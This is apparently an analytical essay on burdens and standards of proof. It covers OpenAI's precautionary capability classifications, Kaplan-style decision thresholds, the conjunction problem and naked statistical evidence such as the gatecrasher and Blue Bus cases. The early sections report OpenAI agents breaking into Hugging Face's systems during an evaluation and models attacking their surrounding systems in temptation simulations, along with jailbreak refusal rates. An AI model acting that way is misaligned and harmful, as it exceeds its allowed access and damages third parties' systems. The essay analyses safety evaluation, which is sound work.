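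In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It used almost the same words when it classified the reasoning version of GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who could not say "for sure" that ChatGPT agent had this ability but thought releasing it without strong protections would be deeply irresponsible. The uncertainty counted against the claim that ChatGPT agent was below High, but OpenAI did not state what standard that claim would have had to meet.

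The company came closer to stating one in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence, but for the purpose of safeguards it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model had reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a stronger claim about what the model could do. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying it was the company's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity.

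Taken literally, a duty to rule out a possibility is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and very few capable models could meet it. OpenAI can't have applied it literally every time. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described the preceding Codex model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI also said flatly that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High in self-improvement. The practice makes more sense if there must first be some evidence of danger, such as test scores near the threshold. It then resembles the treatment of self-defence in a criminal trial, because the evidence of danger meets a burden of production and the side that denies the danger then has the burden of persuasion. OpenAI has not said how much evidence is enough to trigger that second burden.

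OpenAI used the phrase again on 7 August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The burden of proof was now on the claim that Astra was below Critical, and failure to meet it restricted development as well as release. By 18 August, OpenAI was referring to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

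The pause was only partial. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the company let work continue where it satisfied the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI took these measures in response to both Astra and an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation, when other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

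On 1 September the basis of the classification changed, when OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI no longer needed the precautionary rule because it had accepted the claim of danger on positive evidence, and the remaining burden of proof concerned the safeguards.

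The four decisions allocate the burden as follows:

| Decision | Claim with the burden | Standard stated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent treated as High in biology, July 2025 | the model is below High | none |
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | the model is below High | High capability must be ruled out |
| Astra possibly Critical, August 2026 | the model is below Critical | Critical capability must be ruled out |
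| Astra judged Critical, September 2026 | the safeguards are adequate | the risk must be "sufficiently" minimised |

The burden of proof for safeguards also applied to the two models treated as High. A precautionary classification therefore requires the developer to prove that the safeguards work, but does not by itself prevent a release. How much protection it gives depends on how strong that proof must be.

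OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in attempts to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations designed to tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These results show improvement, but OpenAI did not say what figures would have been too low for release. It also planned further protections, such as monitoring and limited access to the most advanced capabilities, so neither test measures the risk that remains. In a later change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

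Outside opinion on the earlier classifications was mixed. The security non-profit NTI, in *Risky Business*, praised OpenAI for treating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the same release, objected that the required security standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Both can be right, since a company may put the burden of proof on claims of safety and still leave the security standard unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework, which gives it a chance to define the standard.

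OpenAI's procedure also gives nobody the job of opposing release. The Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, and senior management can reject its recommendations. In a murder trial, the tactical burden works because each side has a reason to answer the other's latest evidence. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, and they may find evidence against a release. But unless someone has the access and motive to keep looking for objections, a developer can meet its burden simply because nobody has replied.

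## Standards read as probability thresholds

Gordon and Walton did not assign values to the thresholds in the Carneades system, and OpenAI did not say which test results would have kept Astra from release. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to set such thresholds. It treats a standard of proof as a minimum probability and derives that minimum from how bad each kind of mistake would be. One can then calculate the standards that Rudner compared for the drug and the belt buckles.

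### The threshold and the costs of error

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Let A be the cost of accepting the claim if it is false and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is then (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of rejecting is p × R. Accepting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

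- (1 − p) × A < p × R
- A < p × (A + R)
- p > A / (A + R)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| A : R | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 |
| 999 : 1 | 0.999 |

Suppose the board reviewing the medical assistant M thinks a wrongful release nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and gives S a probability of 0.8. Accepting S has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The board should reject S, although S is probably true. (The threshold applies to the probability that S is true, which is separate from the rate of 1 in 10,000 that S mentions.)

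The American legal scholar John Kaplan introduced this reasoning to the law of evidence in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* gives his formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Di is the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty one. This is the formula above with Di for A and Dg for R. When the two errors are equally harmful, as in an ordinary dispute about money, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. In criminal cases the threshold is higher because a wrongful conviction is the more harmful error.

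The simple formula leaves out any difference in value between the two correct decisions. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther 2026) starts from a general version with a value for each of the four possible outcomes. In this version, A is the value of rightly rejecting minus the value of wrongly accepting, and R is the value of rightly accepting minus the value of wrongly rejecting. If the board values a wrongful release of M at −9, a wrongful refusal at −1 and both correct decisions at 0, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If it also values a rightful release at 2, because patients benefit, R rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold falls to 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75.

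Several critics, including the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, objected that Kaplan had counted only mistaken verdicts. Günther defends the simple formula for criminal trials. He assumes that a court should aim only to impose deserved punishment and avoid undeserved punishment, not to secure other benefits such as deterring crime. Convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent then serve justice equally well. He sets the harm of a wrongful acquittal at 1 and lets the harm of a wrongful conviction, s, grow with the severity of the punishment, so the threshold is s/(s + 1). On an illustrative scale where three years in prison count as one unit, a 30-year sentence for murder gives s = 10 and a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91. This fits the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

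The weak point is the assumption that a wrongful acquittal is equally bad whatever the crime. Anyone who thinks freeing a murderer is much worse than freeing a shoplifter will raise R along with A for the more serious crime, and if both rise in proportion, the threshold stays the same. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars still disagree about the values of the four outcomes and the right equations for combining them.

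The law uses one criminal standard for every crime, whereas Kaplan thought that in any rational system the required probability would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. He also said that judges avoid telling jurors to convict above a probability of 0.995 because it would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in 200. If jurors' probabilities are accurate, the error rate would be that high only if every conviction just passed the threshold, and stronger cases would lower it.

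A court must usually choose between two verdicts, but a review board may have a third option, such as trying M in a few clinics. Suppose a trial would bring a loss of 1 if S is false and 0.2 if S is true, with A = 9 and R = 1 as before. The trial then has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of S is between about 0.56 and 0.98. The threshold for full release rises from 0.9 to about 0.98 because the board can get some of the benefit from a trial at much less risk.

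Most of this work concerns past acts. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) considers the proposal to set thresholds in the same way for preventive sanctions, where a court must judge how likely someone is to commit a crime. S is also a prediction, and the same algebra applies to predictions and past events.

### The numbers judges and jurors give

If the legal standards are probability thresholds, the people who apply them should be able to say roughly where the thresholds lie. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared the answers of several hundred American judges with those of 69 jurors and 88 students, who had first listened to a recorded homicide trial and deliberated about it. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed federal judges, and *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, nearly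 all from state courts. The average answers, in per cent, were:

| Respondents | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges (Simon and Mahan) | 61 | not asked | 89 |
| Jurors (Simon and Mahan) | 77 | not asked | 79 |
| Students (Simon and Mahan) | 76 | not asked | 89 |
| Federal judges (McCauliff) | 55 | 75 | 90 |
| Judges (*Legal Standards By The Numbers*) | 54 | 73 | 90 |

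The judges' average probability threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt hardly changed in forty years. Under Kaplan's formula, a threshold of 90 per cent implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A threshold of 75 per cent, for clear and convincing evidence, implies a ratio of three to one.

Individual judges differed much more. Of the 171 who gave McCauliff a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 said 100 per cent. One of them explained that proof must be "100% beyond a reasonable doubt", which is true but doesn't specify how much doubt is reasonable. The federal judge Jack Weinstein pointed out that 100 per cent, read as a probability, would rule out every conviction. When Weinstein surveyed the judges of his own district, one put reasonable doubt at 85 per cent, lower than the 90 per cent the same judge gave for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence,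 the phrase used by the trial judge in *Addington*.

Simon and Mahan's jurors barely distinguished the civil standard from the criminal one, contrary to what the justices in *Addington* had guessed. If these jurors were typical, people who sue for damages often have to prove far more than the law requires.

Using probabilities can change jurors' verdicts. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of experiments, found that plaintiffs won less often under stricter standards when the instructions expressed them as probabilities, but not when the instructions used only words. Simon and Mahan found that 38 per cent of jurors voted guilty if they first had to estimate the probability of guilt, compared with 51 per cent of those who gave their verdict first. The two groups had only 32 and 37 members, so chance could explain the gap, though the students showed the same pattern.

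Judges have resisted treating standards of proof as probability thresholds. Over 90 per cent of those in Simon's survey wanted to keep the existing system. Tribe warned that giving jurors a number would make them deliberately accept a measured risk of convicting an innocent person. In a 2004 robbery case in Washington, the victim had rated her certainty about her attacker at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeal court cited Simon and Mahan's figures and overturned the finding of guilt, while the dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority's comparison of her rating with those figures was loose, because a witness's confidence is only one piece of evidence and the standard applies to the probability of guilt given all the evidence.

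### Missing numbers and dependent evidence

Gordon and Walton objected to reading standards as probabilities because the necessary statistics are usually unavailable and because arguments are rarely independent. Their own weights are not probabilities, since the 0.8 for S and the 0.3 against it add up to more than 1.

Most supporters of the probabilistic reading answer the first objection by saying that they mean degrees of belief, not frequencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), these degrees of belief reflect a careful assessment of the evidence. Frequencies, common sense and experience can all inform that assessment, and a range can replace an exact figure. If the board can say only that the probability of S lies between 0.85 and 0.95, S passes a threshold of 0.8 and fails one of 0.95, but the board cannot tell whether S passes 0.9.

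The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have extended this reply to everyday argument. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to assess an argument by how far it should change a reasonable person's degree of belief in its conclusion. In the theorem's simplest form, the odds on a claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

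In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hair match is 40 times more probable if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent, and a DNA match is 200 times more probable. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, the two matches raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If the odds were 1 to 10,000, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.44. People who agree about all the evidence can thus disagree about the verdict because they started from different odds. Some statisticians recommend showing the result for a range of starting odds, which shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

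Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the hair and DNA matches are independent, and courts have made serious errors by assuming independence wrongly. In the Collins case in Los Angeles, a prosecution witness multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard and a moustache and got odds of 1 in 12 million, although men with beards often have moustaches too. In the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician squared the 1 in 8,543 chance of one sudden infant death and got 1 in 73 million, but a shared genetic or environmental cause could have made the second death much more likely. Higher courts later reversed the convictions in both cases.

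Bayesian networks handle such dependence. A network is a diagram with a point for each statement and arrows showing which statements directly affect the probability of others. Each point has a table of probabilities. If two security cameras face the same spot and one films a man who merely resembles the defendant, the other probably will too, so an arrow between the recordings keeps the second from counting as independent evidence. The board could draw a similar arrow between the test conversations and the clinicians' sessions if the same people had planned both. It could also represent the exception e1 by adding a point for whether the tests are accurate. That point would act like an undercutter, but could weaken the evidence by degrees.

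The computer scientists Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built a network for the Clark case. In their model, the probability of guilt began at about 0.08 and rose to 0.70 with the evidence presented at the trial. It fell below 0.005 when they added the later discovery that one son had been ill.

Using networks resolves the objection about independence but requires even more numbers. A statement that depends directly on ten others, each true or false, needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Few boards could supply these figures for a new AI system. The AI and law researcher Bart Verheij proposed a way to use arguments with or without numbers. He starts with a set of mutually exclusive accounts of what happened, ranked by preference. An argument holds presumptively if its conclusion is true in a top-ranked account among those that fit its premises. The ranking can be based on probabilities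 or made without them, but a ranking alone cannot show whether a claim's probability passes 0.9.

### The conjunction problem

Many claims depend on several things all being true, and the probability that all of them are true can be much lower than the probability of any one. L. Jonathan Cohen raised this objection to reading legal standards as probability thresholds in 1977. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If each point has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, she has proved each on the preponderance of the evidence, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49.

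If ten premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. If they are not independent, that probability can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.50 when no two premises can be false together, because each premise's 0.05 chance of being false then adds to the chance that at least one is false. It is 0.95 when all ten are false in exactly the same circumstances. Dependence can therefore make it more likely that every premise in a chain is true, although it weakens separate tests of the same claim.

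The table shows how the problem grows with the number of premises, each at 0.95. Its last column gives the probability each premise would need in order to guarantee 0.95 for them all:

| Premises | All true, if independent | Guaranteed minimum | Weakest-link rule | Needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
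| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9975 |

Independence hardly changes the last column. With ten independent premises, each would still need about 0.995.

The top claim of a safety case usually depends on all its sub-claims. A reviewer might accept ten sub-claims at 0.95 each, above the figure judges give for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and conclude that the system is safe beyond reasonable doubt. But the probability that all ten hold could be as low as 0.50, which is not enough for a preponderance. The system could still be safe if a sub-claim were false, so the top claim may be more probable than the joint figure, but the argument gives the reviewer no reason to think so.

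Weakest-link rules hide the loss of probability as premises accumulate, because they rate an argument by its weakest part. Under the rules used by Pollock, Freeman and Farley, and the 2006 version of the Carneades system, a thousand premises at 0.95 would support a conclusion as well as one. The 2009 version of Carneades also hides the loss, because once a premise has met its standard, any remaining doubt about it does not carry over to the conclusion. A board using either version could require 0.995 for each of ten premises, but the definitions give it no reason to.

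### Legal replies

The simplest reply is to apply the threshold to the whole claim. The plaintiff would then need a probability of about 0.71 for each of her two points. This keeps the formula intact but conflicts with the usual practice of checking each element of a claim separately. It also makes a claim harder to prove when the law divides it into more elements, unless the evidence for them is closely connected.

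In real cases the evidence is often connected. A network can include a node for the whole story, so that evidence for one event in the story raises the probability of the others. The plaintiff's two points might then have a joint probability well above 0.49, though it still could not exceed the probability of the less likely point. In a safety case with many unrelated sub-claims, the connection may be slight.

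Cohen concluded that legal proof uses a different kind of probability, in which a conjunction is as well supported as its weakest part. His view provides a philosophical defence of the weakest-link rule and matches the practice of checking elements one by one. But his grades do not measure how often a decision-maker will be wrong, so a board cannot weigh them against the consequences of error. He also devised cases where even a high probability seems insufficient for a verdict, which pose a separate problem for probability thresholds.

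The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo compare whole explanations instead. In a civil case, the side with the more plausible account wins. In a criminal case, the prosecution needs a plausible account of guilt, and there must be no plausible account of innocence. In the plaintiff's case, the account with both carelessness and causation has a probability of 0.49. The two accounts in which only one point holds have 0.21 each, and the account with neither has 0.09. If the defendant must commit to one of the other three accounts, the plaintiff wins easily.

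Di Bello (2019) replies in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof* that a suitable reading of the probabilistic standards avoids Allen and Pardo's main criticisms. These are the conjunction problem, the subjectivity of the numbers and the lack of any comparison between the parties' accounts. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018) are more cautious in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, where they count the conjunction problem among three difficulties that supporters must deal with before building a general probabilistic model of evidence.

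Comparing explanations works less well in a safety review than in a civil trial, where two parties put forward rival accounts and one of them must win. Suppose "M is safe" has a probability of 0.4 and there are six ways M could be dangerous, each with a probability of 0.1. Safety is then by far the best single explanation of the evidence, but M is more likely to be dangerous than safe. Allen and Pardo's criminal standard would prevent release if the board found any of the six plausible. To reach a 0.9 probability that M is safe, the developer would have to reduce the combined probability of all six, plus any dangers nobody has thought of, to 0.1.

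## Whether statistics alone can meet a standard

If a standard of proof is a minimum probability, any evidence that makes a claim probable enough should meet it. Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) describes a case where this seems wrong. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 people paid to get in. There were no tickets, and nobody can say how any particular spectator entered. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, so on the probabilistic reading A should lose.

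Suppose 1,000 people attend an event, only 499 of them paid, and the organisers sue one attendee, A, for the admission fee. Cohen thought it manifestly unjust for them to win on these numbers alone, because there is a 0.499 probability that A paid. They could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, although they admit that 499 people have already paid. Lawyers and philosophers call this naked statistical evidence, which is a frequency in a group offered as proof about one member, with nothing specific to that member.

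### Prisoners and buses

People also refuse verdicts that are much more probable than the one in Cohen's case, so its tiny margin doesn't explain the reaction. In Harvard's teaching problem *Prison Yard*, a distant witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard, who falls and knocks himself out. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, then mixes with them again. The prosecutor charges one of the 25. The probability that this man is guilty is 24/25, or 96 per cent, which is higher than the 90 per cent that judges gave on average for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

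The follow-up problem, Harvard's *Prison Yard (1979)*, quotes the legal scholar Charles Nesson, who asked why courts throw out a case like this but let juries decide cases with weaker support. If a second prisoner testifies that he was the one who hid, and half of the guilty prisoners would tell the same lie, his testimony raises the probability of the defendant's guilt only from 0.96 to about 0.962. Nesson says such self-serving testimony would still get the case to a jury. In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979), he held that reasonable doubt rules out inferring one person's guilt from a likelihood across a group without other evidence. This describes what courts do, but a sceptic will ask what is wrong with that inference.

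The bus example comes from a real lawsuit, which the philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver into a parked car and did not stop. Only one company ran a bus line on that street, so the bus probably belonged to that company. The driver sued the company and lost. The state's highest court held that favourable "mathematical chances" were not enough.

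Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two kinds of evidence that a bus belongs to the Blue Bus Company. One is that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, and the other is an eyewitness who identifies the bus as a Blue Bus and is right about 70 per cent of the time. Courts readily rely on the witness but usually not on the company's share of the buses, although a verdict based on either is equally likely to be wrong. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, add that courts often refuse even to admit statistical evidence that is as strong as individual evidence.

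In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells showed that ordinary people also make this distinction. According to *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999), jurors thought a defendant about equally likely to be responsible whether they were given an 80 per cent chance that he had committed an act or evidence of the act that was 80 per cent reliable, but they were reluctant to find against him on the bare percentage. Later experimenters reproduced the effect with the Blue Bus case. The philosopher Ross cites the effect to show that philosophers are not alone in these judgements. The judgements could still be wrong, since people also make systematic mistakes about probability.

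### A causal link to the facts

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspected that people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it lacks a causal link to the act. In her example, a driver crashes to avoid a cab weaving across the road. The driver cannot see the cab's colour, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belong to Red Cab. If a witness said the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why one of its cabs caused the crash. The proportion of red cabs in town has neither kind of causal link to this crash.

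Statistics can have such a link. Suppose a man claims that an employer rejected him because of his race, and shows that the racial make-up of the employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and his rejection, so Thomson counts the figures as evidence about him in particular.

Thomson thought the link matters because without it a jury can be right only by luck. She compared the jury to Alfred, whose friend Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred has good reason to believe that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it. If he tells Bert that he knows, and Bert throws the tickets away, Bert has grounds for complaint even if they would have lost, because Alfred relied only on the odds. A guilty verdict has greater consequences, because officials will punish the defendant. Thomson therefore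 thought that a jury needs evidence that in some way guarantees its verdict.

Thomson's requirement that the evidence guarantee the defendant's liability sounds impossible to satisfy, because no witness is infallible. Thomson answers that the jury only has to be sure of the guarantee to the required standard. In a civil case, it must think it more probable than not that some fact before it guarantees liability. This also seems to answer Smith's objection that the causal link is missing whenever a witness is honestly mistaken, even though the court acts properly in believing him, since the jury can reasonably think there is a link when there is none. But a civil jury may then accept a link that is only slightly more likely than not to exist. If its verdict can depend on luck about the link, it is hard to see why that is so much better than depending on luck about whose cab was involved.

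### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and colleagues begin with another lottery. A woman holds a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place. She has lost, but she doesn't know this from the odds alone. If she had instead checked the winning numbers in a newspaper, she would know, even if the overall chance of a mistake were also one in a million. The difference is that her belief would then be sensitive, meaning that she would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If she had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers.

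The eyewitness's evidence is normally sensitive too, because if the bus had belonged to another company, she would probably have said so. But the Blue Bus Company's share of the buses would have been the same whichever company's bus caused the harm.

Enoch and colleagues nevertheless deny that courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask which legal system a parent would choose for her children: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They regard choosing the first as a kind of fetishism, and they discuss this objection further in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

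Their practical reason for distrusting statistics concerns incentives, an argument they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. In their version of the gatecrasher case, 98 per cent of the crowd have not paid, and John is at the gate deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court will rely on that figure, it will convict him whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. The threat of punishment influences him only if paying would change the verdict. Viewed after the event, this is the requirement that the evidence be sensitive.

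Enoch and colleagues admit that their argument from incentives has limits. It does not apply when no crime will happen unless one particular person commits it, because then there will be no statistics to use against him. A bus company's incentives are also more complicated than John's, since they concern matters such as how long its drivers work. Enoch and colleagues would let courts use statistics where incentives provide no reason to exclude them.

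Cohen's original numbers are a problem for this explanation. Suppose A did not pay. If he had paid, 500 of the 1,000 spectators would have paid, the probability against him would have been exactly one half, and he would have won. The evidence is therefore sensitive, and paying would have protected him, yet the verdict still seems unfair.

Smith raises a similar objection. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that only one of them paid. The police stop Joe with one of the televisions and have no other evidence about him. If Joe is an opportunist who would have gone home without a television had he not stolen one, the evidence against him is sensitive, but a court still should not convict him on it. Conversely, suppose a witness truthfully blames the Blue Bus Company but holds a secret grudge and would have blamed it even if it were innocent. Her testimony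 is insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge does nothing wrong by relying on what she says. Smith adds that a court can't use sensitivity as a standard of proof, because it often has to know whether Joe is guilty before it can tell whether the evidence is sensitive.

In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend a clarified version of the account against counterexamples, replying to the legal scholar Michael Pardo. Pardo thinks the legal test should instead be whether a verdict could easily have been wrong. *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology* (2022) includes both conditions among those theorists have proposed for a proper verdict.

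### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith himself proposes normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If an eyewitness wrongly says she saw a Blue Bus, there must be some reason, such as a hallucination, a lie or a misleading logo. But if the company owns 90 per cent of the buses and the bus turns out to be one of the other 10 per cent, nothing needs explaining. Similarly, nothing needs explaining if Joe turns out to be the one customer who paid.

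A court can apply this test by looking only at the evidence before it. Smith proposes it as a necessary condition for a verdict, but would also keep a probability threshold. He wants both because a witness's mistake would always need an explanation, but so many things can distort what people see that the chance of a mistake may still be high.

Enoch and colleagues object that it is unclear what "calls for explanation", and that a mistake harms the defendant equally whether or not it calls for one. Smith does not explain why the law should care about the difference. One possible reason is that an error with an explanation gives the other side something to look for. A defendant can cross-examine the witness about the light or her eyesight, and any problem he finds is an undercutter. But he cannot learn from the 90 per cent figure that this bus was an exception.

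In a cold hit, the police match DNA from a crime scene to a person's profile in a database, and nothing else connects that person to the crime. Another person could have the same profile by chance, so Smith concludes that a cold hit alone would not meet his standard. Courts have convicted people on little more than a cold hit, though the practice is controversial and some such prosecutions have ended in acquittal or a successful appeal. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if cold hits don't meet Smith's standard, virtually no other kind of trial evidence can. For example, a witness might have seen a stranger who looks just like the defendant.

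DNA evidence fares better under sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues reason that if the defendant had not committed the crime, the police would probably not have found his DNA at the scene. Criminals also rarely know in advance whether their DNA will be found, so relying on it as evidence does not weaken their incentive to obey the law.

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner suggests that proof requires evidence that rules out the relevant ways a verdict could be wrong. The possibility that Joe was the paying customer seems relevant, and nothing rules it out, whereas a court may ignore the possibility that a witness hallucinated unless someone gives it a reason to take this seriously. It is hard to say what makes a possibility relevant. Sarah Moss, another philosopher, gives a moral answer. She argues that we often owe it to other people to keep in mind that they may be exceptions to a statistic.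 Smith likewise thinks that believing Joe is a thief on this evidence does him an injustice, even if the believer tells no one. This is plausible for Joe, but a private belief about a bus company's buses does not obviously wrong the company.

### Accepting the verdicts

Some writers conclude that the courts are mistaken. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that the prison yard case merely makes a 4 per cent risk of error obvious. A conviction based on an eyewitness also carries a risk, but nobody can calculate it as precisely. Shaviro doubts that this difference in visibility can justify a strong moral distinction. A court that followed only the cost formula, which Günther defended in 2026, would have to agree.

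The strength of this argument depends on the numbers. If courts decided all 1,000 rodeo cases for the organisers, they would make 499 mistakes, compared with 501 if they decided them all for the spectators, so accuracy gives almost no reason to find against A. In the prison yard, convicting all 25 prisoners would punish one innocent man, while acquitting them all would free 24 killers. Even someone who accepts Blackstone's ratio of ten to one might prefer the convictions.

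But a court that convicted all 25 would know that one of its own verdicts was false. Some convictions based on eyewitnesses are also mistaken, but the court doesn't know that any particular set of them contradicts the agreed facts. The argument from accuracy also takes the available evidence as fixed. The rodeo's organisers could have issued tickets, and a court that accepts a head count gives them no reason to do so. Together with the argument about incentives, this supports requiring specific evidence where someone could reasonably have provided it, but it gives less reason to reject statistics when no better evidence was ever possible.

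### The gatecrasher in the formal models

In the Carneades system, the organisers' argument is that 501 of the 1,000 people on the seats did not pay, so A did not pay. A's argument is that 499 of them did, so he did. Suppose the audience uses these frequencies as weights and keeps the thresholds from the review of M, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. Treating the other cases in the same way gives:

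| Claim | *Pro* | *Con* | Standards met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A did not pay | 0.501 | 0.499 | scintilla, preponderance |
| The bus was a Blue Bus (70 per cent) | 0.7 | 0.3 | scintilla, preponderance, clear and convincing |
| The prisoner is guilty | 0.96 | 0.04 | scintilla, preponderance, clear and convincing, beyond reasonable doubt |

The claim against A meets the preponderance standard by a margin of 0.002, and the claim that the prisoner is guilty meets the standard of beyond reasonable doubt. If A does not put forward his argument, the organisers' argument stands unopposed with a weight of 0.501, just above α, and their claim meets all five standards. The definitions alone therefore do not prevent these verdicts.

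The audience can refuse to give the organisers' statistical argument any weight. The claim then fails the preponderance standard but still meets the scintilla standard, which ignores weights. The system doesn't supply a reason for this refusal, so the audience would have to take one from an account such as Thomson's or Smith's. Gordon and Walton's later weighing functions could apply that reason to every argument of the same form, so an audience couldn't selectively discount statistics when it sympathises with the defendant.

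Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, because it makes one side's case stronger whenever the other's is weaker. He wanted standards of proof to compare the strength of the two sides' cases, which may both be weak. Weights in the Carneades system allow this. Since neither side at the rodeo knows anything about A himself, an audience could give each a weight of 0.1, and the claim would fail.

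Farley and Freeman's standards rule out the verdict against A more directly. A frequency of 501 in 1,000 gives "some reason" to think that he did not pay, but a frequency of 499 in 1,000 also gives "some reason" to think that he did, and neither argument outweighs the other. The standards do not rule out a guilty verdict in the prison yard case as easily, because 24 out of 25 is plausibly enough for "usually", in which case the prisoner's guilt would meet the preponderance standard.

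An undercutter can also defeat the organisers' argument. Suppose A sat in a covered stand where stewards had checked whether some people had paid, and nobody knows how many there had. This gives a reason to doubt that the figure for the whole crowd supports a conclusion about him. If the audience accepts it as an exception, the argument no longer applies, and the claim fails even the scintilla standard. If someone then showed that 150 of the 200 people in the stand had paid, A would also have a rebuttal.

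The undercutter works because everyone belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and someone has to choose which group's frequency to use. The philosopher Isaac Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between being permitted to adopt a group's frequency as one's own probability and being required to. He also stresses that the choice depends on what people know about the group.

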